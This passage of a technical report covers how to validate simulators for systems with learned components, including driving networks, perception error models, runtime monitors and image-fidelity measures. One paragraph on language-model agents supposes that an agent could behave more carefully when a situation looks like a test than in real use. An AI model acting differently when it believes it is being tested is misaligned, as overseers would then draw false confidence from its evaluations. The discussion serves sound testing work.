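They then damaged the camera images while the cars were driving. They tested 19 kinds of damage at five strengths on three designs, and drove each of the 285 configurations for one lap in simulation and one in reality. They scored each lap from 0 to 15, depending on whether the car left the track, how early, and whether it recovered. The two scores were equal in 58% of configurations. The real lap was worse in 27% and the simulated lap in 15%, so the simulator overestimated real performance more often than it underestimated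 it. In a later analysis of 86 configurations in which the simulated car had a clean lap, the real car failed in 25.

The table totals their results by type of damage to show which types account for the difference. It counts the laps in which the car left the track and could not recover.

| Type of damage | Laps in each setting | Lost the track in simulation | Lost the track in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
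| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Compression, pixelation and distortion | 45 | 6 | 8 |

The real cars lost the track 39 more times than the simulated ones, and blur and lighting account for 36 of those. For noise, weather and compression, the totals nearly match, although different laps may have failed in the two settings. Real images may already contain some blur and uneven light, so the same added damage leaves a worse picture, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a simulator that omits these slight flaws could look accurate until conditions deteriorate.

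Adversarial images produced the opposite result. The researchers computed a faint pattern to make the car steer left or right, and added it to the camera images either throughout the lap or only near a curve. Of 36 pairs of laps, the outcome was worse in simulation in 16 and equally bad in the other 20. One design, Chauffeur, failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its real ones. Stocco and colleagues think that natural noise makes real images harder to attack than clean rendered ones. The fragile patterns described in the previous section may therefore have a stronger effect in a simulator than on the street, at least for this kind of attack.

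The 58% is an unreliable measure of this simulator's accuracy for two reasons. First, the researchers trained separate networks for the two settings, one on simulated laps and one on real laps, so a mismatch may come from a difference between the networks. Second, they drove each configuration only once per setting. Some real laps would probably have ended differently on a second attempt, and without repeats it is impossible to tell how many mismatches were due to chance. The experiment with the two drivers avoided both problems by using one network trained on real data throughout and repeating each scenario, but it covered only three scenarios.

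The network's uncertainty partly predicted the mismatches. To measure it, the researchers ran the network several times on each image with random parts switched off and recorded how much the steering command varied. Among the 86 configurations with a clean simulated lap, 42 had above-median uncertainty, and the real car failed in 21 of those. It failed in four of the other 44. Skipping the track tests for those 44 would have saved about 13 hours but missed the four failures, all severe.

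### Single images and whole drives

Comparing a network's outputs on recorded images is much cheaper than driving a car around a track. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* with three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which their developers had trained on real dashboard video. The researchers generated 100 sunny road scenes in the PreScan driving simulator, then searched the real test video for stretches in which the human driver had steered in nearly the same way. They found a match for 92 scenes.

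For each match, they compared the network's average steering error on simulated images with its average error on real ones, and counted a difference of up to 2.5 degrees as agreement. Autumn's errors agreed in 95.6% of matches and Komanda's in 96.7%, but Chauffeur's in only 66.3%. The three networks had the same training video and simulated scenes. A team that had approved the simulator after testing Komanda would have been wrong to reuse that approval for Chauffeur.

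Chauffeur's error was larger in simulation in all of its mismatches, so the simulator made it look worse than it was. Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had become too dependent on the texture of real images. They think Autumn avoided this because it first converts the images into a map of how things move from frame to frame. This can't be the whole explanation, because Komanda has no such step and its simulated and real results agreed just as well.

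The researchers conclude that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones for testing such networks. That seems generous, because their tolerance of 2.5 degrees is large compared with the errors they were measuring. On the full real test video, the average error was about 0.9 degrees for Autumn, 1.4 for Chauffeur and 1.0 for Komanda. Autumn could have been nearly four times as inaccurate in simulation as in reality and still have passed. The actual differences between simulation and reality were smaller than the tolerance, averaging about 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 2.0 for Chauffeur and 0.6 for Komanda. But even Komanda's difference, the smallest, is more than half its real error. The simulated and real scenes were also only loosely matched. They shared weather and steering but not the same buildings or trees, which could have made the differences larger or smaller.

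In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between a network's outputs on real and synthetic images was at most weakly related to whether the network relied on the same parts of both images.

Haq and colleagues then asked whether a network that does well on single images also drives well. They tested this only in simulation, using 90 scenarios that now included rain, snow and fog. In the open-loop test, which they call *offline*, a network passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. They derived this limit from a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, which covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds and would drift about a metre sideways over that distance if its heading were 2.5 degrees off. In the closed-loop, or *online*, test, the network steered the simulated car and passed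 if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

The offline and online tests gave different results in 41 of the 90 scenarios for Autumn, 57 for Chauffeur and 54 for Komanda. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed offline and failed online. In one scenario, the error was below one degree on every image, but these small errors accumulated over the run and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

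Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of limits. A heading error would take the car twice as far sideways at 60 kilometres an hour as at 30, so a limit calculated for 30 is lenient in faster scenarios. A stricter limit would have caught more failures offline. But the two measures were only weakly correlated for all three networks, and that correlation doesn't depend on the limit.

The researchers also looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough. No condition they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than about 71% accuracy, and the conditions differed between networks. On curved roads, for example, the tests disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur.

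Both tests took place in simulation, so their disagreement is not a sim-to-real gap. The networks failed 224 of the 270 simulated drives, and nobody drove a real car for comparison. The networks may have failed because they drive poorly in general, because their training video lacked the simulated weather, or because the images were rendered. Still, the results support the earlier warning about validating a simulator only on single observations.

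### Which details of an image matter

Haq and colleagues also tested whether colour mattered. When they removed it from the real test images, the steering predictions changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. A simulator could apparently get the colours quite wrong without affecting these three networks, as long as the brightness was right. The researchers therefore did not try to match the colours in their simulated scenes. This kind of test is an easy way to rule out a possible problem, but the result applies only to the networks tested.

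Other networks have been much more sensitive to changes in the image. *Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier tests of a type of network that learned to play computer games from the screen image. Slight shifts of the picture, mild noise or rescaled colour channels made its performance fall sharply, and it performed even worse when it viewed the screen through a real camera.

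Their own experiment shows how completely a network can fail when the images change. They trained a network to look at a robot arm and estimate five numbers: three joint angles and the two coordinates of a target. Their simulator was a very simple drawing of the arm, with a blue disc for the target. A network trained only on these drawings had an average error of 0.013 on new drawings and 13.92 on real photographs. Each of the five numbers should lie between 0 and 1, so even the two most different arrangements are only about 2.2 apart, and the network's answers on real photographs were meaningless. Networks trained only on real photographs also did poorly on the drawings. A team that tests a real-trained component in a crude simulator is in this second situation.

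This result is a decade old, and few people would now test a vision system with such a simple drawing. But the 2025 experiment with the two drivers shows that even a much more careful copy of the scene can cause failures. DAVE-2 is a small network from 2016, and larger models trained on more varied images may perform better on rendered scenes, as CLIP's results with altered pictures suggest. None of these track experiments included such a model, so they don't measure how much of the gap would remain for one.

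### Where simulation predicted reality

Simulation predicted reality well in several of these experiments. The clearest case is the hand-written planner that received true obstacle positions. It succeeded in every run, both in simulation and in reality. It needed only a few quantities, and the simulator reproduced them correctly.

The robot arm provides some evidence that this can work for learned components too. Zhang and colleagues split their system into one network that turned the image into the five numbers and another that chose the arm's movements from those numbers. They trained the movement network in a very crude simulator, but its input was simple enough for most of that learning to remain useful. After they adapted the first network with real photographs and fine-tuned the two together, the arm came within 1.6 pixels of its target, or about 4 centimetres. With direct transfer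 from simulation, it missed by 17.5 pixels, or about 40 centimetres. This evidence is only partial because the fine-tuning also changed the movement network.

Mixed reality also succeeded, matching the real number of failures in every scenario of the two-driver experiment, for both drivers. Almost all of the sensor data was real, so simulation could introduce little error. However, testers need the real car and a real place to drive it, so they can't run thousands of tests overnight. The pasted objects also have to appear in the right place. With two obstacles side by side at 40 centimetres, the pasted outlines overlapped the real ones by 75% (the shared area divided by the total area they covered). At 160 centimetres, the overlap was only 29%. A car that has to react to distant obstacles would need much better alignment.

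Agreement in an easy scenario is weaker evidence that a simulator is accurate. Both drivers completed every run of the easy track in all four settings, so a program that always reported success would have matched reality just as well. The scenarios that revealed the simulator's errors all had failures in at least one setting. A team that validates a simulator only on tasks its system always completes could therefore get perfect agreement and learn almost nothing about whether the simulator can reveal a failure.

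### Language-model agents

These experiments all concern cameras, depth sensors and motion. Systems built on language models, which are networks trained to produce text, need a different kind of simulator. A language-model *agent* may answer customers, operate other software and work through files. Developers can test it with simulated users, which may themselves be language models, and with mocks, which stand in for booking systems or mailboxes. Programmers have long used mocks to test ordinary software, where a mock often only has to return the right fields in the right format because the program uses nothing else.

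The argument about hidden quantities applies here too. Suppose every customer in a mock refund system is called "Test User", every order costs exactly 100 dollars, and every complaint is polite and complete. These details don't affect a hand-written refund program that uses only the order number and the date of purchase. An agent receives all of the text and could respond to any of it. It might handle the mock complaints well but fail with real customers who leave out the order number or change their minds halfway through.

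An agent might also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. Its training text probably included descriptions of software tests, so it could associate names like "Test User" with situations in which mistakes have no consequences. The simulator would give false confidence if the agent were more careful in tests than in real use, and false alarms if it were more careless. We can't infer from the driving experiments how common either effect is, because a driving network's errors with rendered floors and lane markings are a different problem.

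A direct test would follow the same plan as the experiment with the two drivers. Researchers would take real customer requests, build simulated versions with the same facts, and give both sets to a language-model agent and to a hand-written program. If only the agent's results differed between the sets, this would support the strong reading for language-model agents. The researchers would need to include requests that the agent sometimes gets wrong, and to repeat each request several times because an agent can respond differently to the same text.

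## Deciding what the existing simulator can still be used for

A new component rarely makes a whole simulator useless. In the model-car experiments, one simulator produced misleading camera images but adequate obstacle positions. A team that has to re-validate should first work out which parts it can keep, and much of that work is reading and writing.

According to the US Department of Defense's simulation guidebook, a simulator accredited for an earlier project must go through verification, validation and accreditation again for each new intended use in operational testing, whether or not machine learning is involved. The new effort can typically focus on the changes because the earlier one left records. The Army can also approve a simulator for a whole class of applications, which may spare a new application the full process. But testers still need accreditation for their specific use,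 and a class defined before systems had learned components may be too broad.

The early steps are writing down the new use, comparing it with what the simulator was previously approved for, choosing where the machine-learning system will connect to it, and running a quick screening test before deciding.

### Writing down the new use

The statement of intended use should name the decision, the exact version of the component, the conditions, and the largest error the team can tolerate. The guidebook recommends a procedure from the Institute for Defense Analyses in which testers write this statement first. They then choose what to measure, list the factors likely to affect it, and set the acceptance criteria, all before they estimate how much data they need. The team should set its tolerance before seeing the results because afterward it can always choose one that the simulator meets.

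For the invented delivery robot, the statement might be:

- Decision: whether the robot may begin supervised street trials with camera detector 1.0 and the current rule-based planner.
- Conditions: dry pavements, speeds up to 6 kilometres an hour, and daylight, including low sun and deep shade.
- Measurements: where the robot stops, and how close it comes to a pedestrian.
- Tolerance: simulated and real stopping points differ by at most 20 centimetres. The share of encounters in which the robot comes within half a metre of a pedestrian differs by at most two percentage points.

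"Daylight" needed no further detail in the old approval because a laser scanner supplies its own light. For a camera, the term covers very different conditions.

The tolerance also determines how much data the company must collect. If the real share of close encounters is 5%, the company needs about 460 independent encounters to estimate it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. It may prefer to work this out now and accept a looser tolerance.

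### Reading the old approval

Next, the team lists every quantity that the old validation compared with reality, along with the range it covered and the component that used the quantity. The robot company's list is short. US defence projects should find most of the information for such a list in the verification and validation report, one of four standard documents that accompany an accreditation.

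| Quantity | Old evidence | What the new use needs | Gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping point | 200 street runs, within 20 cm | Same brakes, speeds and pavements | No |
| Positions in the object list | No direct comparison | The camera detector's position errors | Yes |
| Missed or invented pedestrians | None, because the simulator always wrote a perfect list | The camera detector's mistakes | Yes |
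| Delay before the list arrives | Laser scanner only | Camera and neural network | Yes |
| Images | None | The detector's only input | Yes |

The old simulator never imitated the laser scanner's mistakes either, but those were apparently too rare or too small to affect the stopping points. The camera's mistakes may be frequent and large enough to affect them.

A quantity can also have a gap in part of its range. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that statistical methods for extending a small set of live data cannot validate a simulator where there is no live data and the system may respond very nonlinearly. If none of the company's camera recordings include low sun, the company should list low sun as a gap, even if it has plenty of recordings from overcast days and from noon.

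### Choosing where to connect

The connection point, where simulated data enters the robot's processing chain, determines which real software the test runs and which part of the simulator needs new evidence. In the new robot, a camera captures light from the street, the detector turns the image into a list of objects, and the planner acts on the list. Simulated data can enter this chain at four places.

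| Connection point | What the test exercises | What it bypasses | What the team must validate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical scene and sensor model | Camera's image-processing software, detector, planner | Physical lens and chip | Surfaces, lighting, lens, exposure and sensor noise |
| Raw sensor data (finished images) | Detector, planner | Whole camera | The detector's response to the images |
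| Intermediate features | Later layers of the detector, planner | Camera and early layers | The features, again after each retraining |
| Object list | Planner | Camera and detector | The mistakes in the list |

The Department of Defense describes the highest-fidelity simulation as one that runs the system's actual software in real time on input from digital models of its sensors. This takes a lot of computation because, as Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM*, a simulated camera has to produce images at the real camera's full resolution and rate. They also considered physics-based sensor simulation underdeveloped, though that judgement is now a few years old.

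Instead of rendering an image, a simulator can directly supply a network's intermediate features, which are the numbers its early layers compute from an image. But these features have meaning only within that one trained network, and retraining can change them all, so few teams are likely to find this worthwhile.

The old simulator can stay in use if it is connected at the object list. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) chose a similar point in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* because sensor simulation is expensive and its output differs a lot from real sensor data. They trained a model to predict what a car's perception and prediction software would output, given a map and the true positions and paths of other road users. A test engineer can sketch these inputs in minutes.

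A team can use more than one connection point. The AI guidebook suggests a series of simulators of increasing fidelity, with the more detailed ones checking the simpler ones. The robot company could run thousands of tests with object lists and repeat a few dozen with images, though it would have to validate the images first.

### Simulating the detector's mistakes

If the simulator simply sends the planner a perfect list, the test shows how the robot would behave with a perfect detector. To make the test realistic, engineers can use a *perception error model*, which replaces the sensor and the detector with a statistical description of the detector's mistakes. Piazzoni and colleagues write it as

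PEM(W) ≈ W + E,

where W is the true list of objects and E is the error. The plus sign is shorthand, since an error can remove an object as well as move it. The planner receives W + E and responds as usual. *CoPEM* (2022) divides the model into two parts for each set of conditions: the chance that the detector finds an object, and the distribution of errors in the object's reported properties, such as its position.

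Engineers fit the model to recordings of real sensor data in which people have marked the true objects. They run the detector on the recordings, match its detections to the marked objects and measure the differences. Piazzoni and colleagues did this with Apollo, an open-source driving system, and nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and split each cell by four levels of visibility. For each cell and visibility level, they estimated five numbers for the position error, which they assumed to be normally distributed, and two for detection.

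The two detection numbers define a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the same object one step earlier. The robot company can estimate them mostly by counting. Suppose it has marked ten frames a second. In one cell, the detector missed the pedestrian in 11 of the 1,000 frames that followed a detection, and in 99 of the 110 frames that followed a miss. The chance of a miss is therefore 1.1% after a detection, 90% after a miss, and about 10% overall.

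The matching rule and the time step both need care when fitting the model. Piazzoni and colleagues let a detection match a true object up to 10 metres away, and they warn that the matching rule affects the resulting model. On a crowded pavement, a 10-metre rule could match a detection to the wrong person. The nuScenes marks are half a second apart, so if a team fitted a chain to them and ran it ten times a second, the gaps in detection would last only a fifth as long as they should.

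Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues tested such a substitute in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021). They fitted a small neural network to the output of a laser-scanner detector in the Carla driving simulator, then drove the same routes with the detector, the substitute and a perfect object list.

| | Detector | Substitute | Perfect list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
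| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

More than half of the collisions disappeared when the simulator used the perfect list, and they reappeared when it used the substitute. In a separate braking test, the substitute reduced computing time per frame by a factor of about 20. However, the detector received simulated scans, so the experiment shows that a substitute can imitate a detector inside a simulator, but not that it can predict what happens on a road.

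Piazzoni and colleagues set the stricter standard that an error model is valid only if the vehicle behaves comparably with the model and with the real perception system. They write that properly validating a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. Checking that the simulated errors have the right size and distribution is easier but probably less effective.

### How error models go wrong

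The detector's average miss rate can be right in the model while the timing of the misses is badly wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van two metres in front of the robot, which is travelling at 6 kilometres an hour and can brake at two metres per second squared. The robot needs about 0.7 metres to stop, so it has just under 0.8 seconds to start braking. At ten lists a second, it can still stop in time after seven misses in a row, but not after eight.

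If each miss were independent with a probability of 10%, eight in a row would happen about once in 100 million such encounters. With the Markov chain above, which has the same average miss rate, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about one in 21. A company that modeled misses as independent would conclude that its robot was extremely safe.

Real systems can have similar thresholds. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking software loses track of a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

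*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of error timing with hand-made error models. A simulated car followed another vehicle while the model randomly removed that vehicle from the list of detected objects. Detecting the vehicle in a larger share of frames reduced collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

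But frequent short interruptions were dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. Each time the software lost track of the pedestrian, it could treat the next detection as a new object with no known speed. As the chance of losing track approached one half, the planner could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

The importance of position errors varied too. They made little difference to safety in the 2020 pedestrian tests. In the 2023 tests, which used a newer version of Apollo and an error model fitted to camera data, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. It never came that close with the laser-scanner model. The two models detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera model's position errors prevented the planner from predicting the collision. A team can't tell which errors are harmless without running its own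 planner.

Even a Markov chain may make the gaps too short. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes runs of misses mainly to persistent hidden features of the object and its surroundings. If one pedestrian in 20 wears a coat that the detector never recognises, at least one in 20 will remain undetected for three seconds. Under the robot's Markov chain, about one in 200 would. To model this persistence, the paper gives each object an extra property, "detectable", that tends to stay the same from one moment to the next.

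Assuming that errors are independent is sometimes reasonable. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, accepts this assumption for position errors caused by rain but not for those caused by a reflective car, because the car stays reflective.

Rare conditions are harder to handle because there may be no data to fit. In the 2023 model, a cell without data takes the average of its neighbours. This is sensible for a cell between two well-observed ones but could be far too optimistic for a dark doorway. Even an error profile fitted to a large dataset may not transfer. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared two detection modes that found different shares of the objects present. A profile fitted to 46,469 objects from KITTI, a public driving dataset, predicted a difference of 0.34 between those shares, but the measured difference was 0.12.

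Averages can hide such problems. In *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026), an error model reduced prediction loss by 2.33% overall, but the improvement was concentrated at large speeds and offsets, where the loss fell by 5.52%. The paper therefore claims validity only for the conditions in which the model was evaluated. The robot company should likewise report results separately for sun, shade and partly hidden pedestrians.

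An error model also produces only the types of mistake that its designers included. The models that Sadeghi et al. and Piazzoni et al. fitted could not report objects that were not there. The vehicle therefore completed more of its routes with Sadeghi's model than with the detector that the model replaced, which sometimes misidentified street furniture as an obstacle and disrupted the planner. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concentrates on three types of error: random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias.

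In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) argue that models which disturb each object separately also miss duplicate detections and errors that affect a group of objects together. They built a larger neural network that treats the whole scene at once, and searched its plausible errors for ones that would make a learned planner crash. The errors they found raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This figure measures the planner's vulnerability to errors chosen to cause crashes, not how often it would crash in traffic.

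Hanselmann and colleagues also note that a detector's errors are specific to its design and trained parameters. When the robot company retrains its detector, it has to refit the error model, even if the detector's overall accuracy stays the same. It can reuse the marked recordings as long as the developers did not train the detector on them. Otherwise the detector would probably make fewer mistakes on the recordings than on a new street.

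### Putting a monitor over the learned component

As the Department of Defense suggests, a cruder simulation of the learned component may be enough when a monitor can override that component, but only in some designs. In *runtime assurance*, the monitor switches the system to a simpler, more dependable controller when it detects a problem.

A cruder simulation is enough if the monitor and its fallback keep the system safe whatever the learned component does. Suppose the robot keeps its laser scanner, and a hand-written rule brakes whenever the scanner detects anything within 1.2 metres ahead. The robot stops in about 1.03 metres, including the distance it travels in the 0.2 seconds allowed for the rule to act, so it will not hit a stationary obstacle that the scanner detects, even if the camera detector outputs nonsense. To test this claim, the company must simulate the scanner readings,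 delays and brakes accurately, but it can replace the detector with a program that sends the worst possible lists.

The guarantee covers only what the calculation assumed. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second covers about 1.5 metres while the robot stops, so a limit of 1.2 metres is too short. The company also needs to enforce the speed limit separately from the learned component.

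*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows the danger of giving a monitor the same perception as the system it protects. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from a safety controller's input for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of the highway runs. The controller had treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object. Testers using a crude simulation of the detector could easily miss these gaps and wrongly approve the controller.

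Some monitors need a more accurate simulation of the learned component. The guidebook describes monitors that check whether an input is unlike the training data, or whether a tiny change to it would change the output. A planner gets no warning when a laser-scanner detector misses an object, so *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that uses statistics from inside the detector to recognise misses. A simulator can test such a monitor only if it reproduces the detector's internal activity, which is harder than reproducing its output. *TRIM* offers the monitor as an additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

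According to the guidebook, testers should check that the monitor detects problems in time, the switching is reliable, the fallback can perform its task, and the parts don't interact harmfully. The robot company still needs a realistic model of the learned component to estimate how often the monitor will interrupt deliveries.

### Screening and deciding

Before starting a full study, the team should run a test that could quickly rule out its preferred connection point. If that point is an object list, the team can delete pedestrians from the old simulator's list for increasingly long gaps and see when the planner fails. If gaps longer than any in the real recordings do no harm, the error model may not need much detail about timing.

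To check the simulator's images, the team can photograph a few scenes, recreate them in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Suppose the robot company does this for 30 scenes, each with one pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian in 28 of the photographs but only 17 of the simulated images. This gap is enough to rule out the renderer for testing this detector, but the company would need proper fidelity measures to find out why the results differ.

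A small screening test can be enough to reject a simulator, but not to accredit one. Even if the detector had given the same answer for all 30 pairs, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

The team can then reuse the simulator as it is, restrict it to fewer conditions or decisions, adapt it, or replace the unsuitable part. Replacement usually costs the most, so it makes sense only if the decision depends on something the other options can't provide. The robot company reaches a different answer for each part of its question.

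| What the company wants to know | What it found | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the robot brake as it does in simulation? | The 200 street runs cover the same brakes, speeds and pavements | Reuse |
| Does the planner act correctly on a correct list? | The planner and its old evidence are unchanged | Reuse |
| Does the planner cope with the camera detector's mistakes? | The old object list contained no mistakes, and eight misses in a row can cause a collision | Adapt: add the new delay and an error model for detector 1.0, then check against live runs |
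| Is the robot safe in low sun? | No marked recordings | Restrict: exclude low sun until recordings exist |
| Does the detector find pedestrians in ordinary scenes? | 28 of 30 in photographs, 17 of 30 in simulated images | Do not use the simulator; test on marked street recordings |
| Does the detector find pedestrians in scenes too rare or dangerous to record? | Neither the renderer nor the recordings can answer | Replace the renderer, or keep such scenes out of the approval |

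## Checking whether the component treats simulated and real input alike

A screening test may show that a detector finds fewer pedestrians in a simulator's images than in photographs of the same scenes, but it doesn't show why. Even if the counts match, the detector may have missed different pedestrians in each set or found the same ones using different clues, so testers have to compare more than the counts.

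*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four measures of how closely a single simulated image matches reality, and *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fifth. In the table, r is a real image, s is its simulated copy, P(x) is the component's output for image x, and P_l(x) is the numbers that the component's layer l computes for x. D is a distance suited to what the testers are comparing, and ε is their tolerance.

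| Measure | The simulated image passes if | What testers need besides the images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input fidelity | D(s, r) ≤ ε | Nothing |
| Output fidelity | D(P(s), P(r)) ≤ ε | A working copy of the component |
| Safety-aware fidelity | K(P(s)) = K(P(r)), where K keeps only the parts of the output that matter for safety | A list of what matters for safety |
| Internal-feature fidelity | D(P_l(s), P_l(r)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer l | Access to the component's layers |
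| Decisive-feature fidelity | D(M(s), M(r)) ≤ ε, where M(x) is a map of the evidence the component used | Access to the component and a method for computing the map |

The rows run roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, but an image that passes one test can still fail the test above it.

### Making paired scenes

All five measures are easiest to use with paired scenes, each consisting of a real scene and a simulated copy with matched content, viewpoint and time.

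Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, made such pairs in a laboratory. They put small red and green cones on the floor and measured the cones' positions with a motion-capture system. They then drove a one-sixth-scale car between the cones, recording its position and the time of each image. In a 3D model of the room, they put virtual cones at the measured positions and moved a virtual camera along the car's recorded path, rendering an image for each recorded time. They had also photographed a checkerboard to measure the real lens's distortion, so that the virtual lens could reproduce it.

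Even these pairs matched only approximately. The camera's images were 1,280 pixels wide and covered about 80 degrees, so a one-degree error in the camera's direction shifts everything near the centre by about 13 pixels. The cones were 3.8 centimetres across and span only about 10 pixels at three metres, so with that error a pixel-by-pixel comparison would compare the cone in one image with the floor in the other.

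Most of the driving research uses ready-made pairs from KITTI, the public driving dataset, and its rendered copy, Virtual KITTI. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) describes how Virtual KITTI's makers calculated the positions of objects such as cars from the real recordings but placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand. The cars therefore match better than the background, which could matter for a network that uses the background.

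Testers can also check the camera separately from the scenery. *TaCOS* (2024) describes photographing a target with grey bars under controlled light, recreating it in a simulator, and comparing how noise varies with brightness in the two images. A match supports the simulated camera's noise model but provides no evidence about the simulated streets.

Whatever measure they use, testers should also apply it to two real photographs of the same scene. If the two photographs differ as much as a photograph and its simulated copy do, the measure can't distinguish the simulator's errors from ordinary variation.

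### Comparing the images

The simplest distance between two images is the mean squared error, the average of (r_i − s_i)² over all pixels i. The structural similarity score SSIM instead compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS use a network trained for another purpose to compute features from each image, then compare those features. Often, though, people validate simulated sensors without calculating a distance. According to *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, the most common way to validate camera and lidar models is qualitative evaluation, such as displaying simulated and real output for comparison.

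Cheng and colleagues prove a condition under which similar images guarantee similar outputs. Suppose the component's output changes by less than ε_out whenever its input changes by less than ε_r. If the simulated image differs from the real one by less than ε_r, the two outputs will differ by less than ε_out. Otherwise, there is no guarantee. ε_r is often tiny, because changes too faint for people to see can alter an ordinary network's answer, so few rendered images will be close enough to the real ones.

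The distance between two images can also be a poor measure of how much their differences matter to a detector. Suppose a simulator leaves out a distant pedestrian who fills 20 by 50 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 image, or about 0.05% of the pixels. If each of those pixels is wrong by half the brightness range, the mean squared error is only 0.00012 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the simulator instead shifts a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel, every pixel in the pattern has the largest possible error, though few detectors would respond differently.

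Lambertenghi and Stocco tested 13 existing measures of image quality on images that neural networks had altered to look more realistic. The scores did not consistently match the behaviour of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping network. A perceptual measure that they fine-tuned for each task correlated more strongly with behaviour than any of the others. Image-quality measures seem to become more useful as testers adapt them to the component's task, so testers may do better to use the component itself.

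### Comparing the outputs

To measure output fidelity, testers run the component on the real and simulated images and compare its answers. For a steering network, Safaei and colleagues score the two steering values, θ_r and θ_s, with exp(−|θ_r − θ_s|/0.2), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. For detectors, a common score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *CADSim* (2023) reports the IoU between the detector's box for an object in the simulated image and its box for the same object in the real one. This needs no human labels because both boxes come from the detector.

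Testers should compare answers object by object, because totals can hide disagreement. If a detector misses 3 of 30 pedestrians in the photographs and 3 different ones in the simulated images, it scores 90% on both sets but gives the same answer for only 24 of the 30. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) bases a measure on the idea that if the detector does badly on an object in the photograph, it should also do badly on that object in the simulated copy.

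A component that passes gives about the same answer for the real and simulated versions of the tested scenes, but it may do so for different reasons. In an example from Safaei and colleagues, a car steers left in the real scene because it detects a pedestrian, and in the simulated one because it detects a road sign. Testers who then move the simulated pedestrian will learn nothing about how the real car would respond.

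### Judging a camera by a detector's performance

Elmquist and colleagues extended output comparison to images without pairs. They argue that testers should judge a simulated camera by how well a perception algorithm performs on its images, because pixels can differ without affecting the algorithm. For each labelled cone, they calculated the IoU between the detector's box and the labelled box. With perfect pairs, they could simply have subtracted the real and simulated values. Without pairs, they compared groups of similar cones:

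1. Choose a cone c and cut out a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around it.
2. Compare the patch with every other patch, using only the labels. The similarity of two patches is the area where both have a labelled box, divided by the area where at least one does.
3. Collect the real patches and the simulated patches whose similarity to c is at least 0.8.
4. Compare the detector's IoU values for the two groups using the Wasserstein distance.
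5. Repeat for every real cone that has a similar simulated patch, and average the distances.

For two groups of the same size, the Wasserstein distance is the average difference between values of the same rank. If the real values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the simulated ones are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the distance is 0.2.

They also reported the share of real cones that had a similar simulated patch, which they call the overlap. When the overlap is low, even a very small distance is weak evidence that the component treats simulated and real input alike, because the distance covers few of the real cones.

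They trained one detector only on real images of the laboratory and another only on simulated ones, then ran both on the near-paired images. The detector trained on real images performed almost equally well on the two kinds, while the other's performance differed greatly between them. Developers usually train on real images and test in simulation, so the first result is more relevant here, and it supports using the simulator. That result is a little surprising, because the simulated images had no noise, blur or light reflected between surfaces. The missing fine detail apparently mattered little for detecting brightly coloured cones.

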